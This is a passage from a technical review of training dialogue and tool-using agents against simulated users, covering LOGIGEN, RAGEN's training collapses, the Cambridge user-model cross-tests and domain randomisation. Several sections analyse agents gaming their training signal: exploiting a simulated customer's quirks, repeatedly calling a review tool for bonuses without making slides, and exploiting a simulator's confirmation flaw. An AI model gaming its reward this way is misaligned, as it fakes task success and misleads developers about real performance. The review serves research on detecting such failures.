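After four passes, each agent seemed to be fitted to its own customer, but after eight, neither did. Repeated tests of the same agent had standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points, so both the early gaps and their disappearance may be noise. Bao and colleagues don't claim a stable advantage for either customer. Their result doesn't contradict LOGIGEN's, because they trained for only 40 updates, while the fall in LOGIGEN began after about 600, and because their two customers are probably more alike than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1.

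### Whether the agent exploited its customer

The LOGIGEN curves are good evidence of over-optimisation in one run but much weaker evidence of exploitation. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave extra hints or more favourable answers. They print no transcripts from either agent, so they give no example of such a question, and they report no count showing that such questions became more common during training.

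The agent may have lost a skill that DeepSeek-V3.2 never required. Suppose DeepSeek-V3.2 usually asks how much a refund will be, while GPT-4.1 waits for the agent to mention it. The training reward doesn't depend on what the agent tells the customer, so the agent could gradually stop volunteering the amount. On τ2-bench, it would still pass when DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer but fail when GPT-4.1 does. This would produce the same curves without the agent manipulating anyone.

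The 0.1 agent's higher training reward, which Zeng and colleagues also treat as a sign of exploitation, may just mean that a predictable customer is easier to serve. At a temperature of 1.0, the customer is more likely to leave something out or say something confusing, which would lower any agent's reward. Learning may also be slower, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and with a variable customer some of the differences between attempts are due to luck. Running a fixed reference policy with both customers would show how much easier the 0.1 customer is before any training.

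According to the paper, the 0.1 agent's "true task competence degrades" late in training. A test with one mismatched customer can't establish that, because the agent may have become worse only with GPT-4.1. Testing with several mismatched customers would make the result much less likely to depend on one model's oddities.

GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect substitute for people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six user simulators with 351 real sessions. The best simulator scored 70 out of 100 overall, and the τ2-bench customer built on GPT-4.1 scored 59. The lowest of the GPT-4.1 customer's three component scores was 33, for the part based on how satisfied real users were with nine agents. The late fall in LOGIGEN is therefore a reason to worry about how the agent would perform with real customers, but it does not measure that performance.

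Transcripts would help to settle whether the agent exploited its simulated customer. If a certain kind of question became common after step 600, researchers could remove it from the agent's messages and measure success again. A drop with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1 would be direct evidence that the agent was relying on a quirk of its training customer.

### Raising the temperature as a remedy

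Zeng and colleagues recommend making simulated customers more varied, and the simplest way to do that is to raise the temperature. A question that works only if the customer gives one exact reply earns reward less often when replies vary, so training reinforces it less. In their experiment, the agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

However, the higher temperature may have only delayed the fall. The 1.0 agent earned less reward at each stage, so it might have been at an earlier point on the same hump-shaped curve. In Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the position of the peak depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and two agents can move different distances in the same number of steps. LOGIGEN's main run also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, though such a penalty is usual. Comparing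 the two agents at equal distances from their starting point, or training the 1.0 agent for much longer, would show whether it had avoided the fall.

Temperature also can't produce behaviour that DeepSeek-V3.2 would almost never show. Zeng and colleagues call it an initial step and suggest using several models as customers, giving them varied personalities, and having them interrupt or make mistakes.

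Experiments by Bao and colleagues suggest that training with less helpful customers doesn't necessarily make an agent better at serving them. To make customers less helpful, they replaced each sentence of the customer's replies with the inaudible marker 40% of the time. On τ2-bench's retail tasks, an agent trained with ordinary customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with ordinary customers and 41.2% with partly inaudible ones. An agent trained with partly inaudible customers succeeded 47.1% of the time with ordinary customers and 39.2% with partly inaudible ones. Training on a mixture of customers gave 51.0% and 43.1%, and the small gain with partly inaudible customers was within the noise.

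Removing sentences is a harsher change than varying the wording, so this doesn't show that a higher temperature fails. The training method also seems to matter. Bao and colleagues had a smaller agent write down what each task required and what was still missing, and used these notes to compare attempts that had reached the same situation. After a short imitation stage, the agent trained with partly inaudible customers on the other set of booking tasks. It succeeded with these customers 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO without the imitation stage.

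### The customer behind the 79.5% score

In LOGIGEN's best-known result, its main 32-billion-parameter agent solved 79.5% of τ2-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both training and that test, so this is a score on the matched simulator. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer for several of the competing agents in the paper's results table.

| Agent | Customer in the test | Overall success (%) |
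|---|---|---|
| LOGIGEN, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, its starting model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-4.1 | 72.0 |
| MUA-RL-32B | GPT-4.1 | 47.0 |

The agent scored 38.8 points higher than its starting model, a very large improvement. The comparison is fair in that both faced the same customer, but some of the gain could still come from familiarity with DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent's 7.5-point lead over Qwen3-Max is much harder to interpret. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found that changing only the customer can move another agent's retail score by more than 20 points, so the lead could be larger or smaller if both models faced the same customer.

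The main agent trained with the simulated customer at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that held up better in the experiment. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in the agent's reinforcement learning and in the conversations it first imitated. A version trained only by imitation, on the full set of 20,000 conversations, reached 77.5%, 2 points below the main agent, so a modest loss with unfamiliar customers could cancel the main agent's lead. Zeng and colleagues already had GPT-4.1 set up as a test customer, but they report no score for the main agent with it.

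## RAGEN: training that breaks down in its own environment

LOGIGEN's agent kept its score with its own simulated customer, but an agent can also get worse in the environment it trains in. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to play small games over several turns. Many of the agents improved for a while, and then their performance on the same games collapsed. We can classify this failure without a second simulator because the matched score fell.

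### Four games and two algorithms

In Bandit, the agent chooses between two options called Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15. Dragon gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is higher. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box onto a target in a small grid. It can't pull the box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and each move goes the intended way only one time in three. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a request.

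The agents started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters, or 3 billion for WebShop. For each update, the agent made 16 attempts at each of eight starting positions. The researchers trained some agents with GRPO (LOGIGEN used a variant of it) and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and compares each result with that prediction instead of with the group's average. The researchers measured success on 256 fixed starting positions per game.

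In Bandit and Sokoban, agents trained with PPO or GRPO improved and then collapsed, though the PPO agents collapsed later. In Frozen Lake, PPO was less stable than GRPO, perhaps because slippery moves make rewards hard for a critic to predict. Both algorithms did well in WebShop, but those runs lasted only 100 updates, while runs in the other games lasted up to 200.

RAGEN calls the collapse the "Echo Trap" because the agents ended up repeating themselves. Before training, the Bandit agent gave varied reasons for preferring either option. By step 150, it mostly produced variants of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." Dragon is the right choice in Bandit, so the repetition is not in itself a loss of skill. Repetition does more harm in a game like Sokoban, where each position needs a different answer.

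### The warning signs

The RAGEN researchers tracked three quantities besides the average reward. The first was the spread (standard deviation) of rewards among attempts at the same position. The second was entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about its next word. If word $j$ has probability $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

For three candidate words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, $H$ is 1.03. For 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%, it is 0.04.

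The third was the size of the gradient. The gradient is a list of how steeply the training objective changes with each of the model's parameters. Each update moves the parameters along the gradient, so when its size spikes, a single update can change the policy abruptly.

| Game | Spread of rewards (PPO) | Average reward (PPO) | Gradient spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
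| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps' warning in Frozen Lake and none in Sokoban. In Bandit, its low point may only reflect the agent learning to pick Phoenix, since the researchers describe it as learning the safe choice first. An agent that always picks Phoenix gets a reward of exactly 0.15, so its rewards have no spread. The gradient spikes came too late to serve as a warning, and the researchers treat them as the point after which recovery is unlikely.

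Entropy is harder to interpret. In *RAGEN*, it declined steadily in healthy runs and rose quickly or moved erratically in some of the collapsing ones. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, found a sharp rise in entropy at each collapse they studied, mostly in models trained on mathematics. When they blocked the updates that they predicted would raise entropy, training stayed stable in all four of their settings. When they also blocked updates that would lower it, training collapsed sooner than with no blocking, in one case at about step 250 instead of 500. This is good evidence that rising entropy helps to cause such collapses, at least in those settings. But *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents, describes a collapse in which entropy falls and stays low.

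*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a collapse in a much larger model, a coding agent with 30 billion parameters. Over 29 steps, its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Entropy rose, while the size of the gradient showed no clear trend. A much clearer sign was the number of turns per attempt, which fell from 18.9 to about 1. The agent had stopped calling its tools and was writing the commands as ordinary text.

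### How repetition feeds on itself

GRPO gives attempt $i$ an advantage, which is its reward $R_i$ compared with the rewards of the other attempts in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The collapse can then develop as follows:

1. A phrase or plan earns some reward, so the updates make it more likely.
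2. Attempts at the same position become more alike and earn similar rewards.
3. Similar rewards carry little information about what to do differently. If all 16 are equal, every advantage is zero and the position teaches the agent nothing.
4. Other parts of the update keep acting, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They push the same way whatever the position, so the agent's reasoning depends less and less on the position in front of it.

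*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, states step 3 mathematically. If the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the task's contribution to the gradient is at most a constant times that standard deviation.

RAGEN tested the idea by training four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the positions, sorted by how much rewards varied. The agents trained on the two quarters with more varied rewards reached 21.1% and 19.5% success, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The result fits the mechanism, but positions with varied rewards are also of medium difficulty, which might make them better practice for other reasons.

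*CIGPO* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent that answers questions by reading documents improved at first, then broke the required answer format in every attempt. All its attempts scored the same, so the learning signal was zero and training could not correct the agent. For this reason, Verma warns that a training loss near zero does not prove convergence.

### Repairing the optimiser

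The main fix in *RAGEN* was training only on the positions where rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, dropping the least varied quarter extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and dropping half prevented the collapse. Agents trained with GRPO benefited less. The researchers also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and let each update raise a word's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%. Both changes raised success and delayed collapse.

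None of these repairs changed the games or the scoring. If the same model does well at the same game with a different optimiser, neither the game nor the model's capacity was the obstacle, which is direct evidence of optimisation failure.

However, preventing a collapse does not make a policy good. With the repairs, agents reached 20.3% in Sokoban and 21.8% in Frozen Lake, while agents that imitated solutions found by a search program reached 74.6% and 23%. The repaired Sokoban policy was therefore at least 54 points short of what was possible in its own environment.

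*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a repair can identify the cause. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model on household tasks described in text, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agent also earned a bonus, at most 0.1 in total per attempt, for predicting what it would see next. Its success rate fell to about 1%. It had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, like someone who sits in a dark room to avoid surprises.

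Dividing by the standard deviation caused the problem. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the bonuses had been 0, 2, 4 and 6. So whenever a whole group failed, the tiny bonus produced a full-strength update. Making the bonus ten times smaller did not help, but removing the division raised success to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training without the bonus.

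The collapsed agent scored poorly even on the reward it was trained on. It could earn at most 0.1 per attempt, while an agent that succeeds half the time earns about 5. The algorithm was not maximising the reward, so this was an optimisation failure, though it might look like a badly designed reward. The repaired result comes from one training run, but every run that kept both the bonus and the division ended badly.

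A repair that targets the right cause can still fail if it is tried too late. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after a collapse, success stayed at zero at all 11 later checkpoints. A developer who tried the repair only on the last checkpoint would wrongly conclude that the optimiser was not at fault. *Long-MDR* resumes training from a checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

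### When the ability survives the collapse

A matched score can fall to zero while much of the agent's ability remains. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. During training, the model began to confuse the special markers that open a tool call and end a turn, until it produced almost nothing but those markers. They then gave it unfamiliar tasks in two formats.

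| Training | Original benchmark, training format | New tasks, training format | New tasks, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| GRPO alternating with imitation and written reflection | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The collapsed policy scored zero on the new tasks in the training format but almost as well as the untrained model in the other format. The failure was in how it wrote tool calls in the training format. Its remaining ability was limited to simple tasks, since neither model solved any of the multi-turn tasks in the other format.

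Alternating reinforcement learning with imitation repaired the matched score but cut the score in the different format from 26.0 to 12.0. A developer who watched only the matched score would have thought the repair a complete success. Repairing an optimisation failure can evidently leave a policy more closely fitted to its training environment, so the mismatched test is worth repeating afterwards.

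### Declines that the reward curve hides

The steady matched curve in LOGIGEN is good evidence that task success had not collapsed, but weaker evidence that the policy had not declined in other ways, because several kinds of decline show up late in the average score or not at all.

The RAGEN-2 researchers describe one they call template collapse, in which the agent's reasoning is varied but has little to do with the problem. For a problem $X$ and reasoning $Z$,

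$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

$H(Z \mid X)$, which entropy monitoring measures, is the variety of reasoning on a single problem. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about which problem prompted it. The researchers estimated mutual information by checking how often a piece of reasoning was more probable given its own problem than given any other in the batch. In training without filtering, this measure fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure correlated only modestly with success, at 0.39, while entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

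Whole-task success can rise while individual decisions get worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to write programs over several turns. Its whole-task reward rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of its individual steps, measured by the tests each version of the code passed, fell by 0.097. In the same situation, the trained agent made a better move than the untrained one only 46.8% of the time, but it did so 67.3% of the time just after a mistake.

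The agent had become better at recovering from errors but no better at avoiding them. With fewer turns allowed, its advantage shrank, and on some tasks disappeared or reversed. A tighter turn limit therefore acts as a mismatched environment, and the pattern is closer to over-optimisation than to optimisation failure. This pattern would matter for an airline agent, which may not be able to undo a mistaken cancellation.

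The curve may also show the wrong quantity. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a slide-making agent's average training reward rose from −0.93 around step 100 to −0.24 around step 300, although the paper lists a collapse as under way by then. At step 1,000, the agent used all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews slides, and made no slides. Each successful call earned a small bonus, whether or not there was anything to review.

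Even a curve that tracks real success may be too short to show a collapse. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) repeated the training of Search-R1, an agent that answers questions using a search engine, ten times. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000.

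## The Cambridge dialogue experiments: three user models tested against each other

RAGEN's agents failed in the environment they trained in. In a 2005 experiment at Cambridge University, by contrast, a policy did very well with the simulated user it trained on and badly with another. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking policies on three user simulators and tested them on simulators they had not trained on (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). The policies were simple enough to inspect by hand, so the researchers could see what each one did and explain its scores.

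### Three simulated callers

The experiment concerned spoken dialogue systems that book travel by talking with a caller. Developers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulated caller used to train it. Schatzmann and colleagues objected that this amounts to testing on the training data.

They started from 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four travel-booking systems, from ATT, BBN, CMU and SRI. They reduced each utterance to its intention, so that "I want to go to London" became a label for giving information, the detail concerned (destination city) and its value (London). The simulated callers exchanged these labels with the system and never produced actual sentences. All three user models, as the field then called user simulators, learned from the same recordings:

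- The Bigram model chooses the caller's reply from the system's last action alone, using the probability $P(a_u \mid a_s)$ that user action $a_u$ follows system action $a_s$.
- The Levin model allows only the expected kinds of reply. If the system asks for the destination, the model has one probability that the caller gives it and others for how many extra details the caller volunteers.
- The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a goal and a simple memory, so the reply also depends on what the caller wants and has already said.

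A companion paper, *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young), measured how well each model predicted real callers' replies in recordings held back from training.

| User model | Predicted actions that were correct (%) | Real actions that the model predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Levin | 38.0 | 31.6 |
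| Pietquin | 40.2 | 33.4 |

The Levin and Pietquin models were clearly better than the Bigram model, but neither was close to a real caller.

### The booking task

The policy had to get four details of a one-way flight from the caller: origin, destination, date and time. Each detail could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. In each turn, the system could request each detail, confirm it implicitly, confirm it explicitly or leave it out. That gives $4^4 - 1 = 255$ combinations, excluding the turn that leaves out all four details, and hanging up brings the total to 256 actions. A few rules blocked pointless actions, such as confirming a detail the caller had not yet given.

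The system earned 20 points for completing the booking and lost 1 point for every action it took. It was trained with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. After each turn, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next state. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

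For testing, the researchers used a score that gives credit for partial success. A system earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and lost 1 point per action, so a perfect call would score a little under 200.

### A high score that did not transfer

The Bigram-trained policy scored 129.9 when tested on the simulated caller it was trained with (standard error 6.0 over 100 calls). The best handcrafted system, from BBN, had scored 108.2 in its recorded calls. By the usual test, the learned policy was 20% better than the best human design, but the comparison favoured the learned policy because the BBN system had been talking to real people.

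With the Pietquin model as the caller, the same policy scored 62.9, with a margin of 14.3. The transfer gap was 67 points, far more than chance would explain, and the policy was clearly worse than the good handcrafted systems. It also did badly with the Levin model. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models, however, transferred well to the Bigram model, where the scores of all three policies were statistically indistinguishable.

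The policy trained on the Pietquin caller scored well above 129.9 with it, higher than any of the three policies scored with the Bigram caller, so the Pietquin caller was not simply harder to serve. The Bigram caller was a poor test because a policy with a serious fault scored about as well with it as two policies without that fault. A developer who tested only with the Bigram caller would have had no reason to prefer either of the better policies.

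### Why the training was probably not at fault

Each policy trained for 100,000 cycles, by which point the estimates in its table had settled. Schatzmann and colleagues then ran the training for 1,000,000 cycles, and none of the policies changed. If the Bigram-trained policy had been undertrained, ten times as much training should have changed at least some of its choices.

The cross-test gives a second reason to rule out optimisation failure. Neither of the other policies served the Bigram caller significantly better than the Bigram-trained policy did, so there is no sign that training missed a better way of serving that caller.

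The researchers tested only finished policies. They found a large transfer gap, but their results do not show whether the policy's score with the Pietquin caller rose and then fell during training, as LOGIGEN's score with GPT-4.1 did, or was low from the start. Testing saved checkpoints on both callers would have settled this.

### Confirmations that only one caller answered

The fault in the Bigram-trained policy was its use of implicit confirmations. An explicit confirmation asks the caller to check a detail, as in "You're flying to New York, is that right?" An implicit one mentions the detail, usually while asking for something else, as in "What day are you flying to New York?" The caller can correct the city if it is wrong and otherwise gives the date.

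In many states, the Bigram-trained policy only made an implicit confirmation, like saying "New York" and then waiting. A real caller may well say nothing, since there is no question to answer or error to correct.

The Bigram caller usually replied to an implicit confirmation because of how the model's probabilities had been estimated. In the recordings, callers often spoke after a turn that contained an implicit confirmation, but they may have been answering a question in the same turn. The Bigram model links each user action to each system action separately, so these replies also raised its estimated probability of a reply to the confirmation. It could not capture the possibility that a caller might stay silent after a confirmation on its own. The Levin and Pietquin callers were much less likely to reply to one, especially if the detail was correct, and the policy could repeat itself for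 several turns to a silent caller.

Schatzmann and colleagues attribute the low score to the penalty for long calls. But that penalty is only 1 point per action, so a fall of 67 points from it alone would take dozens of wasted turns. Some of the loss probably came from the 25-point penalty for each detail the policy failed to confirm.

This is much better evidence of simulator exploitation than LOGIGEN offers, because the researchers identified the behaviour, the flaw that rewarded it and why it failed with other callers.

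### The flaw all three callers shared

The policies trained on the better models also had a fault, which the cross-test did not reveal. All three policies opened the call by asking for all four details at once. On average, the learned policies requested more than 90% of the details still unknown in each state, while the four handcrafted systems requested between 24% and 43%. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives an example in which the system asks for the origin, destination, date, time, airline and choice of seat in one turn, and the simulated caller answers everything.

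Real callers would probably forget some of the questions, and the speech recogniser would make more mistakes with a long answer. Some callers would hang up. None of the three models included these effects, so asking several questions at once carried no penalty.

An invented example shows how strongly this favours long lists of questions. Suppose the caller answers each request with probability 0.8, however many requests the turn contains. Obtaining four details one at a time takes $4/0.8 = 5$ turns on average, while asking for every missing detail in each turn takes about 1.8. Since each turn loses a point, any competent learning algorithm will learn to ask for everything at once, and better training would only make the policy more likely to overload people.

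Because all three callers tolerated the questions, replacing one with another could not expose the problem. With $J_D$ as the policy's score with real users, the amount by which the matched score exaggerates its performance is

$$J_A(\pi) - J_D(\pi) = \big(J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi)\big) + \big(J_B(\pi) - J_D(\pi)\big).$$

A cross-test measures only the first bracket, the transfer gap. If a shared flaw adds 40 points to both $J_A$ and $J_B$, the gap stays the same and all 40 points go into the second bracket. The researchers found the overloading by examining the policies' behaviour and comparing it with that of the handcrafted systems.

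The companion paper's realism tests could not have exposed it either, because the system used to generate their conversations asked at most one question per turn. The tests therefore did not show how the simulated callers would react to four questions in one turn.

Simulators built on language models have a similar flaw, because they tend to be more forthcoming than people. Zhou and colleagues devised an index of resemblance to people that runs from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. They also rewrote the prompt of one simulator, built on GPT-5-mini, to make it behave more like the people they had studied. Some of its habits became more like those of the people, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

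If every test simulator volunteers information too readily, an agent that never learned to ask for it can pass with all of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the agents still rank in the same order.

### A check against recorded calls

Schatzmann and colleagues lacked the resources to test their policies on real callers, so they looked for evidence in the calls they already had. If a learned policy is good, the recorded calls in which the system acted similarly to that policy should have gone better than the rest.

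For each recorded call, the researchers compared the system's action at each turn with the learned policy's ranking of the possible actions. An action counted as 1 if the policy ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the average over the call was that call's similarity to the policy. They then correlated similarity with test score across 643 calls.

| Policy trained on | Correlation between similarity and score |
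|---|---|
| Pietquin model | 0.28 |
| Levin model | 0.21 |
| Bigram model | 0.16 |

The order matches the quality of the user models, and the Pietquin-trained policy also came first under two other definitions of similarity. But the correlations are weak, since even at 0.28, similarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

The researchers treat the Bigram result as statistically insignificant because its correlation is below 0.195, but that threshold is appropriate for about 100 calls. For 643 independent calls it would be about 0.08, so all three correlations are probably real, even allowing for repeat callers. The check ranks the Bigram-trained policy last but does not show that it is useless, so it is weaker evidence against the policy than the researchers suggest.

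The correlations may also have a cause other than good policy. When the speech recogniser makes few mistakes, the system has less to repeat and the call scores well. If such calls also happen to look more like the learned policy, the two will be correlated even if the policy does nothing to help. Pietquin and Hastie, in a survey of ways to evaluate user simulators, call the method very interesting but see its main drawback as the need to define similarity between policies, which they say could be a research topic in itself. (Pietquin also designed the best of the three user models.)

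The recordings contain little useful evidence about the overloading problem. The handcrafted systems asked for less than half of the missing details at a time, so hardly any calls could show how people react when asked for all four at once. Recorded data can test a policy only where earlier systems behaved somewhat like it, and none of the handcrafted systems behaved like this policy.

### Changing the noise as well as the user

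Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, asked which training conditions produce a policy that works in other conditions. They used one type of simulator and varied the user's cooperativeness and the noise, which is the chance that the system has misunderstood a detail. The cooperative user replied with probabilities estimated from the same collection of travel calls that the Cambridge group used. The uncooperative user chose at random among all possible replies and was as likely to stay silent as to answer. Lemon and Liu combined each user with low or high noise.

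The system had to obtain three details. Its reward was the percentage chance that the results it presented included what the user wanted, minus 5 points per turn. The researchers trained each policy on about 8,000 conversations and tested it on 1,000 in each condition. The columns below are the training conditions.

| Tested with | Cooperative, low noise | Cooperative, high noise | Uncooperative, low noise | Uncooperative, high noise |
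|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 74.72 | 54.86 | 54.48 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.64 | 50.08 | 21.07 | 25.36 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.67 | 27.84 | 37.62 | 39.37 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 9.99 | 14.40 | 8.93 | 10.22 |

The policy trained with a cooperative user and high noise did best in three of the four tests. Lemon and Liu conclude that a developer who does not know how noisy the real setting will be should train with high noise. One possible reason is that a policy trained with high noise learns to confirm details, which loses a few points when noise is low but prevents mistakes that would lose more points when noise is high.

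The transfer gaps in this table are misleading on their own. The policy trained with a cooperative user and low noise scores 73.66 in its own condition and 9.99 with an uncooperative user and high noise, a gap of almost 64 points. But the best of the four policies scores only 14.40 in that test, about 4 points more, so nearly all of the gap reflects how hard the test is. Comparing policies within a row removes this effect.

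It also changes one of the paper's conclusions. Lemon and Liu write that policies trained on uncooperative users did well with cooperative ones, but not the other way round. The raw scores give that impression because cooperative users are easier. Compared with the best score in each row, policies trained on uncooperative users fall 20 to 29 points short with cooperative users, while those trained on cooperative users fall at most 16 points short with uncooperative ones.

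Comparing scores within a row can also reveal optimisation failure. The best possible policy for a simulator cannot lose to any other policy on that simulator. Yet in three of the four conditions, the policy trained on the test simulator lost to one trained on a different simulator. With an uncooperative user and high noise, it scored 10.22, while the best policy trained elsewhere scored 14.40. Its training had therefore fallen at least 4 points short of the best achievable score on its own simulator, which could not have been seen from its own score alone. The paper describes the pattern as surprising but does not draw this conclusion. It reports only one policy for each condition, so repeated training runs might change which policies win.

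In a later Cambridge experiment, *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues varied how predictable the simulated user was. Their simulated tourist's behaviour depended on 23 random choices, with probabilities estimated from real conversations. A second version always took the most likely option, and so matched real users' individual replies more closely, because the most likely reply is the safest guess. But the policy trained on it did significantly worse with the other simulators, whose varied behaviour was missing from its training. LOGIGEN's agent, trained with a simulated customer at temperature 0.1, had a similar problem. The Cambridge policies were not tested with real users, so the experiment does not show which would have served them best.

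### Six simulators and human ratings

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, credit the Cambridge group with proposing cross-tests as a cheaper alternative to human testers. For their own study, they ran a larger cross-test and also hired human testers, so we can see how well the cross-test predicts the human results.

The experiments used six simulated users, each trying to find and book a restaurant. Three followed handwritten rules for what to do next, and the other three learned what to do from recorded conversations. To word their messages, some simulators filled in sentence templates, some retrieved sentences that real users had written, and some generated new ones. One of the learned simulators used a single neural network that learned both what to do and how to say it.

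The researchers trained one system on each simulator and ran each system 200 times with each of the six simulators. Then 100 crowd workers per system tried to complete a restaurant task and reported whether the system had solved their problem. A partial solution received half credit.

| Training simulator | Success with own simulator (%) | Average success with the other five (%) | Solved according to people (%) |
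|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 54.1 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 50.0 | 82.3 |
| Learned, single network | 77.0 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

A developer who trusted the matched scores would have chosen the system with 99.0%, which people rated second from last. The system with the highest mismatched average was also the one people rated highest. Excluding the single-network system, which came last on every measure, the correlation with people's ratings is −0.76 for the matched score and 0.82 for the mismatched average. Five systems are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is large.

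The mismatched scores predicted each system's performance with people much less accurately. The system trained on the learned user with templates succeeded only 23% to 36% of the time with the three rule-based simulators, but it scored 78.1% with people. Shi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to users who ask whether there are other options. Only the rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking this, so systems trained on the learned ones got less practice at answering. A mismatched simulator can exaggerate a real weakness if it brings up the difficult situation more often than people do.

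One mismatched simulator can also rank two systems in the wrong order. On the learned simulator with retrieved sentences, the system trained on learned templates scored 97.5% and the one trained on rules with generated sentences scored 96.5%, but people preferred the second system by 12 points.

The Cambridge results had suggested that a more realistic user model trains a better policy, but Shi and colleagues found that this depends on what "realistic" means. Ten volunteers read conversations by all six simulators and gave the learned user with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74. The rule-based user with retrieved sentences scored 3.74 but trained the better system. The learned simulator mostly followed the common paths through the recorded conversations, so its conversations read naturally but left a system unprepared for less common ones. *MIMESIS* recommends judging a simulator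 both by its resemblance to people and by how well policies trained on it transfer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* extends the cross-simulator table to language-model assistants.

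## SPOTA: measuring over-fitting to a set of physics simulators

The Cambridge group had only three simulated callers, but roboticists can make as many simulators as they like by changing a mass or friction setting in a physics simulator. They call training on many such versions domain randomisation. A policy trained on 30 versions may still over-fit to those 30, and the developer has to decide when it is ready for other versions.

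Muratore and colleagues proposed SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), a method for making that decision. It trains a policy on a set of simulators, estimates how far the policy falls short on new ones, and adds simulators until the estimated shortfall is small.

### Domain randomisation

Developers don't know the exact friction in a robot's joints or delay in its motors. With domain randomisation, the developer gives each uncertain quantity a range or a probability distribution and draws new values for each simulator. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually first build a simulator close to the real robot, so that the randomised versions will cover the real robot's behaviour. For a machine that balances a ball on a tilting plate, Muratore and colleagues randomised 21 quantities, including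 the ball's mass and a delay of up to 0.06 seconds before each command takes effect.

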